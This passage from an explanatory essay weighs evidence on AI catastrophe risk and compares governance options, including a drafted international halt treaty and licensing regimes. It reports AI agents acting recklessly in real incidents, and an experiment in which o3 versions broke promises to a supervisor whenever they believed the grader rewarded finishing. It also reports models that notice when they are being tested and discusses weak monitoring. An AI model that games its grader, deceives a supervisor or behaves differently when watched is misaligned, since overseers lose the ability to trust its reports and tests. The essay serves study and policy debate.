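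None of this looks much like a hidden plan. Anthropic reviewed several incidents in which Claude acted on the real internet and found two recurring problems: "biased reasoning", in which the model disregarded signs that its surroundings were real, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. These are milder problems than power-seeking, but the pessimists never claimed that a dangerous system had to be malicious. A very capable system might be dangerous merely because it was reckless about people.

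Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks. By contrast, AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

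### What training teaches

A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to do whatever will earn a high score behave identically as long as the scoring is good. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at tasks). OpenAI had given these versions no safety training.

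The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on fabricated documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy would keep the promise more often than the second if the model cared about its developers' wishes, and less often if it cared about its score.

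| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the late version was honest when honesty seemed likely to score well, and mostly dishonest otherwise. Højmark and colleagues saw the same upward trend in morally neutral choices of coding style, such as which kind of loop to use. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that taught it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 points.

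We can infer little from these numbers about the o3 that OpenAI released, because safety training might have changed the result. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks. Still, the experiment could have come out the other way, and it is about as direct a test as anyone has run of the premise that training can reward the right behaviour and produce the wrong goal. It also suggests that more tests may not help, because a model that correctly guesses what each test rewards will pass them all.

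Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got a more hopeful result in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and tested how the models themselves behaved in quite different, fictional dilemmas. Misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents explaining the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the models' test scores but not their results in separate audits, so giving a model reasons seems to have worked better than training it repeatedly on the right answers.

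This is real evidence against the idea that training can only teach a system to look good. But it comes from particular tests of older models, and Anthropic's researchers do not think the problem is solved. Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, wrote in a December 2026 update on his team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, because a few methods can generalise well while most don't. Nobody has shown that the methods that generalise well now will keep working on models that are much better at recognising tests.

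Some of the people closest to the work treat the behaviour of current models and the safety of later ones as separate questions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones. He wrote this before the incidents of July 2026.

### Why the present risk is probably low

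Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the dangers from the company's own models and rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. It bases this conclusion on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser problems. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is.

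METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but not with most of the reasons for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put much less weight on safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

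The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A sceptic can reasonably point out that independent reviewers, who had good reason to look for danger, still thought catastrophe unlikely.

But a case for safety that depends on limited capability gets weaker as models improve. If a system can't cause a catastrophe, its goals don't matter much. Once it can, people have to rely on its goals or on their ability to contain it, and Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence on both too weak to support that. The evidence that justified a low rating in July might therefore not justify one for a stronger model, even if alignment had not got worse.

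In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and agreed with it, partly because the model's abilities were limited. By June 2026, such limits had become harder to find. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

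This means that developers will soon need a different argument for safety from the one they mainly rely on now, though it doesn't show that the next model, or the one after it, will be dangerous. Nobody currently has such an argument, but if alignment research supplied one, the sceptics would be right about the outcome.

### Estimates of the probability

Researchers have asked several times for a single estimate of the risk. In the largest survey, in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts spent months arguing with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, published his own estimates in 2023 and returned to the subject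 in November 2026.

| Who | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | 5% (median) |
| Other researchers in the same survey | 2023 | The same outcome, caused by a failure to control advanced AI | 10% (median) |
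| Christiano | 2023 | An AI takeover | 22% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | An AI takeover within three years | "a high risk" |

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in the questions. Christiano's 22 per cent was for a takeover, which people might survive. He also gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, because that could happen in other ways too. Quoting one figure rather than the other as his "probability of doom" can make him sound about twice as worried. His 2026 remark to an audience in Toronto included no probability, but three years is a strikingly short period.

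The researchers' answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way it could disempower people, so disempowerment by that route can't be more likely than disempowerment by any route. Yet the group that Grace and colleagues asked about the narrower event gave a median probability twice as high as the median for the broader one, probably because mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for the same chance of automating every occupation was 2116. Only about 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

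Forecasting skill doesn't solve the problem. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust their forecasts of how fast AI will progress, though being wrong about mathematics does not make them wrong about extinction. The two groups hardly moved closer on AI, even after months of discussion with prizes for persuasive arguments.

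In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer panel when AI would outdo nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. A takeover might not require AI that broadly capable, but people who think it is more than twenty years away expect much slower progress than Christiano does.

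Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should give such figures little weight. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither a record of similar cases nor an accepted theory to work from, so their numbers mostly express a feeling. Nobody can check afterwards whether people who gave 5 per cent were better judges than people who gave 50, because the event can happen only once, if at all.

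This is a reason to doubt low estimates as much as high ones. It would be a mistake to reject the pessimists' 90 per cent as guesswork and then plan on the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Even a 0.38 per cent risk to a population of eight billion amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, more than enough to make the choice of remedy matter.

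## The case for halting development by international agreement

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence think the only adequate response is to stop building more capable AI everywhere, possibly for decades. MIRI's technical governance team has worked out this position in the most detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty to show what a prohibition like the one in the October 2025 statement could look like in practice. They argue that a prohibition would be justified even if the chance of extinction were 10 per cent rather than MIRI's 90 per cent, because that is still far more risk than governments accept from any other technology, including nuclear power.

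### Why stop, and why everywhere

Many proposals would let development continue under licences or international safety standards. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence, so nobody can write a safety standard for inspectors to enforce.

Advocates of a halt also think a single failure could be irreversible, so people would have to stop before a dangerous system exists. They would set the limit on training well below the frontier, because nobody can predict how much training would produce such a system. Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce, because once somebody has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, governments have to control how people use every copy of it as well as what they train next.

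A country that stopped alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching the current frontier. Superintelligence could take much longer, so a lone pause would not necessarily let a rival build it first.

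A short pause might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, as some AI companies hope. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies were much more careful than they are today. But AI systems may be too dangerous to rely on by the time they are strong enough to solve the problem. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. They would therefore prepare for a long halt and let governments end it early if alignment turned out to be easy.

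### Four paths

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a worldwide halt with three alternatives. The first is a US national project, in which the American government races to build superintelligence before anyone else and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. The second is a light-touch approach, in which governments mostly leave the companies alone. In the third, the great powers hold AI back by threatening to sabotage any rival project that looks dangerous.

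| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and mostly follow from their descriptions of each path. A halt rates well largely because its description includes worldwide cooperation, which is the hardest part to achieve. If countries attempted a halt and then abandoned it, the result could be a race or sabotage, with the risks of those paths. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement, and they call it an incomplete strategy because it leaves open who would eventually build superintelligence and how.

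For now, advocates of a halt are asking only for MIRI's proposed "off switch", which would let governments stop AI development if they chose to. Countries could build one without agreeing on how likely extinction is, because the monitoring it requires would also help prevent misuse by terrorists and others.

### What countries would agree to

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the system day to day. The treaty defines a superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before training a model, so the treaty limits things that inspectors can measure.

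The main limit is on training compute. Countries would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

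Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but compute is the best available substitute because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. It is a crude substitute because a long training run on poor data can produce a weak model, and nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous one.

People could evade the training limits by training in secret, so the treaty also covers hardware. Nobody could keep a cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly any hobbyist could afford. Companies would still own their chips and could keep using them to run existing models. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to its destination, and the council could cap yearly production so that no country accumulated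 enough chips for a sudden attempt to build superintelligence.

The research limits would probably be the most controversial part of the agreement. They would cover work that makes general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, the design of better AI chips, and methods for training outside monitored sites. Countries could not fund, publish or teach research that the technical body had prohibited. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

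Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could take what the draft calls "protective actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware, even in a country that had never signed. Other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face attack if it later tried to build a superintelligence.

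The authors cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Both show that countries sometimes use force against a technology they fear. But these precedents are much less relevant to China and the United States, the two countries that matter most here. If either broke the treaty, enforcement could mean one nuclear power attacking another, so the agreement would survive only while both wanted it to.

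The halt would have no fixed end date. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might also first want answers to mass unemployment and concentrated power.

### Two models against the limits

DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released with open weights in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. This is four times the limit, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. People could keep using the existing model because its weights are already public, but they could give it at most 10²³ FLOP of further training, one-fortieth of the original amount.

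Suppose a university group wants to train a much smaller model with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP on 16 H100s. At a realistic but fairly optimistic speed, the chips together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the run takes less than four days. It needs nobody's approval. A training run 20 times larger, at 10²³ FLOP, would take 73 days on the same chips, and both inspectors would have to approve it.

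Training DeepSeek-R1 would take about eight years on those 16 chips. The hardware limit supports the training limit because a developer using the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored could enter the range that requires approval after about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited range.

### Counting chips

Barnett and Scher argue that governments can control compute because advanced training needs many chips, chips are easy to count and, in large numbers, easy to detect, and few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory that AI chips use.

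Large data centres are also hard to overlook. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can detect the buildings, the heat and the power lines. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest sites because these could be used to break the training limit fastest.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments would register it |
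|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Most of the world's AI chips are in a few large facilities, so under the draft treaty governments would be monitoring most of them within days. Small clusters are much harder to find, and the draft is not quite consistent about the deadline for them. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the timetable in the appendix allows two years for the smallest. The count would also be incomplete from the start, since by the draft's estimate smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

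Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables can limit a site to running models. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check the results. If none of this gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. Monitoring built into the chips might eventually replace many visits, but by one estimate robust versions are two to five years away.

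The draft's procedure for inspecting suspected secret sites looks too weak. A country could request an inspection at short notice, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse such an inspection, although no member has ever requested one. The draft partly makes up for these vetoes by letting both countries use their own satellites and intelligence agencies.

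### Why a fixed limit wears away

AI progress comes from better training methods as well as chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, a model of the same ability would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years and less than 10²² a few months later. A developer could then train it on 16 chips in a week without needing permission.

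Progress can also come in jumps. Today's language models use a network design called the transformer, which, according to the same estimate, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would have. Steady improvement would give the technical body time to lower its limits, but a sudden discovery might not.

The draft treaty set its limits for the training methods of mid-2025. If methods have kept improving at the same rate since then, a permitted run just under 10²⁴ FLOP would now achieve about as much as a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP did at the time, which is the scale of DeepSeek-R1. Governments signing the treaty today would have to lower the limits or accept more capable models than the draft was meant to allow.

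Each reduction would bring more people under supervision. If nobody restrained research, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor those computers too. The authors doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong anyway. They dislike restricting research, but they see no other way to make the limits last.

### Checking what researchers do

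A method for training AI more cheaply has no factory or power line for inspectors to find, and it may be short enough to explain in a conversation. But people usually have to test such methods on chips, which inspectors can look for. A later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), reports that about half the innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments are much easier to detect.

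The number of researchers with the relevant skills is also limited, and Scher puts it in the thousands or tens of thousands. In an estimate he calls speculative, making the work a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave.

Scher then lists 28 mechanisms that could help countries check on one another:

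- Eight concern covert projects. They include protected channels for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, and international search warrants.
- Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. An AI system might review all their code for forbidden research and report only suspicious findings, or auditors might work in their offices, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.
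- Five check how people use declared chips. The most valuable may be a review of each large training run for unfamiliar methods, because these could be the product of forbidden research done elsewhere.
- Three aim to stop the spread of algorithms, data and AI systems that can do AI research.

Five of the 28 do not verify anything in the usual sense. For example, training researchers in the rules might prevent violations but would not reveal any.

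Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects, and automated review to work best for declared organisations. Governments could set up whistleblower schemes and interviews quickly, but many of the checks on chips still need years of research. He warns that governments could misuse several of the mechanisms for surveillance or political repression. He is uncertain how easy verification would be overall.

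AI progress makes a halt harder to enforce. As long as research needs skilled people, inspectors can look for them as well as for chips, but if an AI system can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of the system. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement, they could say that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That is now hard to maintain, given METR's estimate of how much AI accelerates Anthropic's work. A treaty signed today would therefore need to closely supervise how people use existing models, which the draft mostly avoids.

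Governments could probably verify a ban on very large training runs, at least for the next few years. It is much less clear that they could verify a ban on research, and without a research ban the limit on training would gradually stop working.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback of a halt is that people would lose the benefits better AI would have provided. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses to industry and the end of America's technological lead. They reply that people would keep the AI they already have and could still develop it for particular uses. This is only a partial answer, because general-purpose models have produced some of the most impressive recent results. If countries had adopted the draft agreement when it appeared in November 2025, its compute limit would probably have ruled out the models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026.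 Someone who expects similar advances in medicine should count the delay as a serious harm and weigh it against a risk whose size nobody knows.

Some proponents of a treaty to halt development agree with critics that governments currently lack the will to sign one. They expect leaders who come to understand the danger to want a treaty, and they propose smaller steps in the meantime. The United States and China might begin with a joint declaration that neither will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Next, the two countries would set up secure lines between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after these steps, while testing ways to verify them.

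Two governments that both fear superintelligence might still not agree to halt its development if they fear each other more. Early cooperation could help by showing each side what the other is doing. Past agreements are only limited grounds for encouragement. Countries have banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but Barnett and Scher point out that such technologies usually had only modest short-term benefits. AI will be extremely valuable to companies and armies until the moment they have to stop developing it.

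A more practical objection is that programmes could continue in secret. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and its authors hope that people inside a secret project would fear its goal enough to report it. They admit that nobody can predict how well this would work. If leaders suspected a violation, they might have to choose between keeping to the agreement and abandoning it to build a superintelligence themselves.

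A treaty that tracks researchers and monitors computers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They would limit abuse by giving inspectors narrow powers, sharing control among countries and making the treaty's operation more transparent. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon, but if it is distant, as sceptics believe, people would be accepting the surveillance for much less benefit.

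### National bans

Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligent AI. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), he urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". He doesn't trust companies to restrain themselves. A month earlier, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) highlighted a report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out one of its models having "critical" hacking ability, the highest risk rating in its safety framework.

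Miotti and MIRI both want to stop anyone from creating a superintelligence anywhere, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for countries to coordinate to prevent it. MIRI's plan starts with an agreement between two governments, while ControlAI tries to win over lawmakers one country at a time. ControlAI has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany, and more than 125 UK lawmakers support its campaign.

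A single parliament can pass a national ban without waiting for the United States and China to trust each other, but the ban would do little by itself to slow the race. If even an American pause gains only months, a British one would gain less, unless it led other countries to follow.

British supporters of a ban seem to recognise this. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that it did not support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament was due to debate it on 13 November, but backbench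 bills rarely become law without the government's help.

Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that American lawmakers also have a bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects to how Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal defines superintelligence, because by its sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. MIRI's compute limits avoid this kind of dispute, because anyone with access to a training run can measure its size, but they would also ban many models that fall far short of superintelligence.

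At the United Nations in September, world leaders called for pacing and coordination in AI development. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed this in his *Statement* (2026) but said that the urgent situation required practical solutions. The leaders' call is much closer to the first step on MIRI's path than to a halt.

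## The case for continuing under binding supervision

Many people who take the danger seriously would let AI development continue, but want governments to treat frontier AI like aircraft and medicines, which companies may sell only after showing that they are safe. Anthony Aguirre's institute organised the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition, yet most of what he asked governments for in September 2026 fits this approach. He wants governments to license AI companies, make those companies liable for harm, and exclude them from national markets if they ignore basic safety requirements. He would halt only the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement.

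Advocates of a halt object that nobody can write a safety standard for a superintelligence. Supporters of supervision can answer that a regulator doesn't need to know how to make a system safe to refuse it a licence. The developer has to prove that the system is safe, and if it can't, the system stays unbuilt or unused. A strict enough regulator would in effect ban superintelligence until alignment is solved, while allowing weaker systems to go ahead. MIRI's treaty would stop development far below the point of danger, whereas licensing would let developers approach that point one model at a time and would rely on somebody noticing when to stop.

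### What each rule would prevent

A licensing requirement would stop a developer from building or using a dangerous system that nobody outside the company had examined. Many proposals apply only when a company releases a model, so they would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Aguirre wants companies to guarantee safety both before they develop a system and before they release it. Either kind of licence depends on a regulator that knows who is training what and can tell good evidence of safety from bad.

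Mandatory evaluation would supply that evidence. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen, and for dangerous behaviour, such as lying to a supervisor. They hope to catch a system with the wrong goals before it has much power. This approach assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it would elsewhere, which the experiments on reward-seeking give good reason to doubt. Tests of ability are somewhat more reliable because testers can train a model to do its best at a task, though the model might still hide what it can do.

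Incident reporting is meant to address the worry that people will get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligent AI. If companies have to tell regulators and one another about every serious failure, engineers can correct a fault while its effects are still small. Flying became very safe partly because of incident reporting. This works only if small failures come before large ones, and if companies detect and admit their own failures.

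Liability discourages companies from building and selling risky agents. A company that has to pay for the damage it causes will spend more on avoiding it, and the government doesn't have to decide which precautions are worthwhile. However, a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue it after an extinction. Suppose a six-month delay would cost a developer $20 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The delay is worth $100 billion to society in expectation. But if the developer is worth $500 billion, the delay saves it only $5 billion in expectation, so it goes ahead without the delay.

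In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in which courts could award large punitive damages for smaller accidents that might easily have been catastrophic. Companies would then pay for the risk while they still can. Aguirre would add criminal liability for executives, who can go to prison even if their company has no money left.

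A government can gain some influence over developers it can't inspect by controlling access to its market. Even a country without frontier developers can refuse to let a foreign company sell there until it meets conditions. This works only if the company wants the customers more than it dislikes the conditions. It does little to restrain a laboratory that earns its money elsewhere, and it has no effect on model weights that people have already downloaded.

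An international body would try to slow the race between countries by setting common standards and checking that each country enforces them. For this to work, the countries with the most advanced AI would have to join.

### What 272 experts expected

No government has supervised frontier AI for long enough to show whether supervision prevents catastrophes, so the most systematic evidence is a survey of opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to the most eminent. Participants rated only the risks they said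 they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. Participants did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

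| Risk | Chance of catastrophe under business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |
| Racing between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Of these five risks, participants expected mitigation to help most against racing, where their estimate fell by more than half, and least against centralised power. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Mitigation lowered every estimate, but none fell below 5 per cent. Adding the figures together would be a mistake, because one disaster could count under several risks.

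These numbers are judgements, since nobody has observed either scenario. The same people answered both questions, and they would naturally give a lower figure for a world in which somebody was trying to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work, and they deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, so one participant may have imagined strict licensing and another a little more voluntary testing. The study therefore shows that specialists expect some kind of effort to help, which is much weaker than evidence that licences or mandatory tests work.

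The panel was probably more worried than experts in general. Some participants had volunteered, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The study's definition of a catastrophe also includes events far short of an existential one. Hurricane Katrina, for example, did more than $100 billion of damage. But participants answered before AI agents attacked real companies in July 2026, and they might be more worried now.

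The study better supports a simpler argument for regulation. Participants thought that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable to these risks, while governments and the developers of general-purpose models were the most responsible for reducing them. A developer that slows down to make its model safer pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Economists usually expect companies in that position to take too little precaution unless the law requires more. Saeri and colleagues add that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. The risk would still be intolerable if the panel's estimates were ten times too high, since nuclear regulators demand much less than a 1 per cent chance of a major accident.

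### Nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and disease

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. The work of Üzümcü's former organisation provides a third precedent.

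In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, along with American security guarantees that made a bomb less necessary for many allies. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep track of uranium and plutonium in countries that have promised not to build weapons. But they missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran while under inspection, and it was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty also didn't stop the existing nuclear powers from building tens of thousands of warheads.

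An inspector who has measured a stock of plutonium knows roughly how many bombs it could make, but nobody can tell what an AI model will do by inspecting its weights. AI chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, but the weights they produce are a file that somebody can copy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a closer match, because the chemical industry, like the AI industry, is huge, mostly private and mostly harmless. Inspectors regularly visit commercial plants without shutting the industry down. By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. But international investigators found that Syria, which joined in 2013, used sarin against a rebel-held town in 2017. The convention made cheating harder to do and easier to prove, but it couldn't force a determined government to comply.

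Disease control is the best precedent for cooperation between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, and the World Health Organization declared success in 1980. While it was cooperating, the Soviet Union was also secretly producing smallpox for weapons. International health rules resemble incident reporting, since governments must notify the organisation within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. A country that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and tourists, so it has a reason to delay. An AI company would have a similar reason to delay reporting a dangerous failure. The health rules were in force when COVID-19 appeared, but the disease still spread around the world within months.

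All three precedents show that inspections and common rules can reduce a danger even when some countries cheat. But governments agreed on nuclear inspections only after Hiroshima, on the chemical convention after decades of gas attacks, and on eradicating smallpox after it had killed hundreds of millions of people. Enough people survived those disasters to learn from them. Supervision of AI would have to work before the first existential disaster, though governments might learn from smaller incidents like those of July 2026.

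### The rules in force

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion might accept the maximum fine of €600 million as a cost of doing business, but losing the European market would hurt it much more.

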